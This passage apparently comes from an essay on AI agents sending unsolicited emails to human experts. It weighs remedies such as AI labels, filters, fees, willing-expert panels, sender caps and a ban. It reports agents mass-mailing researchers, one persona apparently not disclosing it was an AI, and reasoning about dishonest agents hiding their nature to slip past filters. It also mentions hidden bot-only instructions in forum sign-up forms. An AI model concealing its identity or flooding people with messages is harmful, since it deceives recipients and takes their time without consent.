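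The complaint was mostly about sign-up pages, and the agent reported that mail servers accepted six of its first seven messages. But the same reasoning applies to email. Suppose a filter blocks every labelled email from an agent and catches 80 percent of the unlabelled ones. An honest agent then reaches nobody, while a dishonest one reaches 20 percent of its targets. If the recipients instead put labelled emails in a separate folder and read a quarter of them, the honest agent reaches 25 percent of its targets, more than the dishonest one.

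Recipients can reward honesty without giving agents free access to their time. The objection also weakens as detection improves, because agents gain little by hiding what they are when a filter classifies text as accurately as The Pragmatic Engineer's seems to have.

A second email that Schneier published suggests a simple way to get agents to label their emails. Its author, also an AI agent, said it had surveyed sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. Of the 257 sites that require an application, eight had instructions, hidden or visible, meant only for bots. On the largest of these, bots were instructed to ignore the other questions and give the answer to 24 + 24. A professor could put a friendlier version on a staff page, asking agents to include a certain word in the subject line, and set the mail program to sort by it. An agent trying to be honest would include the word,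 and a careless one might include it without meaning to identify itself.

Some of Schneier's commenters preferred to charge for access. One proposed a fee of $0.00001, which would have made ColonistOne's whole campaign cost about two cents. That might cover a web server's electricity, but two minutes of a professor's time is worth at least a dollar. A refundable deposit of one dollar would make an agent choose carefully whom to contact. But a fee that applies only to emails labelled as coming from AI would give senders another reason to leave off the label.

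### Experts who have agreed in advance

If agents ask only people who have signed up to answer, experts don't need to block them or unsubscribe. Agents can request a professional's review on two marketplaces, Experts Know and Pearl (from the founder of the question-and-answer site JustAnswer). The experts consent by joining, know that the customer may be a machine, and are paid for their work.

Vendors claim that their reviewers are qualified and that review makes an answer safer, but there seem to be no independent tests of these claims on questions from agents. The studies of expert calibration found that a licence alone is weak evidence of accuracy. It would be more useful to measure how often reviewers catch a planted error, how long they spend on each answer, and how many paste the question into another language model. A marketplace is well placed to collect these figures because the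 same people answer many questions and can agree to occasional tests.

Expert networks such as GLG and AlphaSights have long connected investors and consultants with specialists. They screen their experts, pay them by the hour and forbid them to disclose confidential information. These rules help, but they can fail. In 2014 a jury convicted the fund manager Mathew Martoma of insider trading after a neurologist he had met through GLG leaked him the results of an Alzheimer's drug trial. The neurologist was earning about $1,000 an hour and knew the rules. An agent might not recognise that an answer contains confidential information, although its written questions would leave a record for a compliance officer.

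Many users cannot afford to pay experts. At $300 an hour, a twenty-minute answer costs $100, about what Parnell spends on ColonistOne in a month. Sixty such answers would have cost $6,000, but he spent only $250 to $300 to get sixty replies because the researchers gave away roughly $5,700 worth of their time.

Coverage is a bigger problem, because marketplaces attract professions with many members and steady demand, such as law and medicine. If 80 people in the world work on some method for counting animals, and one researcher in a hundred joins a panel, there is a 45 percent chance that none of the 80 has joined.

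Learned societies could fill part of this gap. If 100 members of an ecological society each agreed to take two questions a month, agents would share 200 answers a month, and the society could reject questions that a textbook answers. Public question-and-answer forums are a free alternative where people choose which questions to answer, though many restrict posts by AI. After the organisers stopped their emails, the AI Village agents had a similar idea. Within hours they built a web form where people could ask for help, with a consent box and a limit on requests, but they never received approval to launch it.

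### The options compared

| Measure | Who must act | What it would have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to say that an AI is writing | Provider of the agent | Danjou's first exchange with "Elif" | Fewer replies |
| Data protection notice in the first message | Operator | Gives recipients a name to complain to, where the law applies | A paragraph in every letter |
| Marketing law | Operator or platform | Many of iLands' sales emails | An opt-out system and a postal address |
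| Approval of each new recipient | Operator | The requests to Zhao's colleagues, and probably most AI Village notes | The operator's time, and a risk of careless clicking |
| Cap on each sender | Operator or email service | About 95 letters from ColonistOne instead of more than 2,100 | Delay for urgent questions |
| Cap on letters to each recipient | Platform | Most of Sebo's 40 emails | Somebody has to choose which letters get through |
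| Shared do-not-contact list | Platforms and email services together | Letters from other agents after a refusal | Upkeep, and little effect on those who ignore it |
| Filters and bans | Recipient | The pitch to The Pragmatic Engineer | Lost human letters, and more email for unprotected people |
| Panels of willing experts | Experts, and operators who pay | Nearly all of the known cases | Fees and gaps in coverage |

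The measures that are easiest for senders to adopt, especially disclosure, would have changed the fewest cases. Only someone who can see letters from many agents at once can provide the measures most useful to a person in Sebo's position.

### Prohibition, opt-in or labelled open contact

People who accept that experts should be free to refuse still disagree about what an agent may do when an expert has expressed no preference.

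Willison argues for a ban because he thinks the choice to take up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". Unlike an agent, a person who writes to a stranger has some idea of what it is like to receive such a letter, and a reputation that suffers if the letter is foolish. The ban would also be less restrictive than it seems, because an agent could still find the expert and draft the question for a person to send.

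Damien Charlotin, in a comment on Schneier's post, argues that agents should contact outsiders in some circumstances, for example to report wrongdoing or get legal advice. This is the strongest reason to allow exceptions, but many urgent cases already have a designated place to report them. Drug regulators accept reports of side effects from the public, and many companies publish a contact for security flaws in a standard file on their websites. An agent that finds a dangerous drug combination can therefore write to a regulator instead of choosing a professor to contact. The harder problem for prohibition is that a human's decision to make contact may become no more than clicking a button, as Passi and Singh would predict.

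Supporters of opt-in can reply that it hardly matters to the expert whether a person or a machine chose to bother her. Only advance agreement lets her set the subjects, the price and the number of questions, and refuse by doing nothing. They can add that a question nobody will pay for may not be worth twenty minutes of her time. This argument is persuasive for companies, but much less so for a student or a patients' group whose agent has one good question and no budget. Opt-in also leaves experts in most small fields out of reach until somebody organises them.

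The case for labelled open contact starts with existing scholarly practice, in which anyone may write to anyone and the recipient decides whether to answer. Some of the people who answered ColonistOne did so in detail, and Danjou enjoyed his exchange with Elif, so at least a few recipients would lose something under a ban. A label lets everyone else decline with little effort. Email has had a standard header for automatic messages since 2004, and if agents used it, many mail programs could sort agents' messages with a single rule. Agents can also be courteous, as when the one that wrote to Kgomo ended its message with "no is a complete answer".

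Labeling emails as AI-written does not limit how many an expert receives, however. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes its writer getting more than a dozen emails from iLands agents in three days. One agent corrected a poem on his site's error page and identified itself as an AI. The disclosure made him no less angry, partly because he is a freelancer and the agents were offering to do his research for about $25.

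Much of this disagreement is about volume. Few experts would probably mind one labelled email a month on a subject they care about, but nearly all would mind forty a week. Open contact is therefore defensible if somebody can limit the total, which no individual sender can do. Google and Microsoft could, because they run the mailboxes and see every email that arrives. They could let a professor accept, say, three labelled emails from agents a month and return the rest with a note that the quota is full. Until such a quota exists, Willison's rule is the safer default, and an operator can follow it today.
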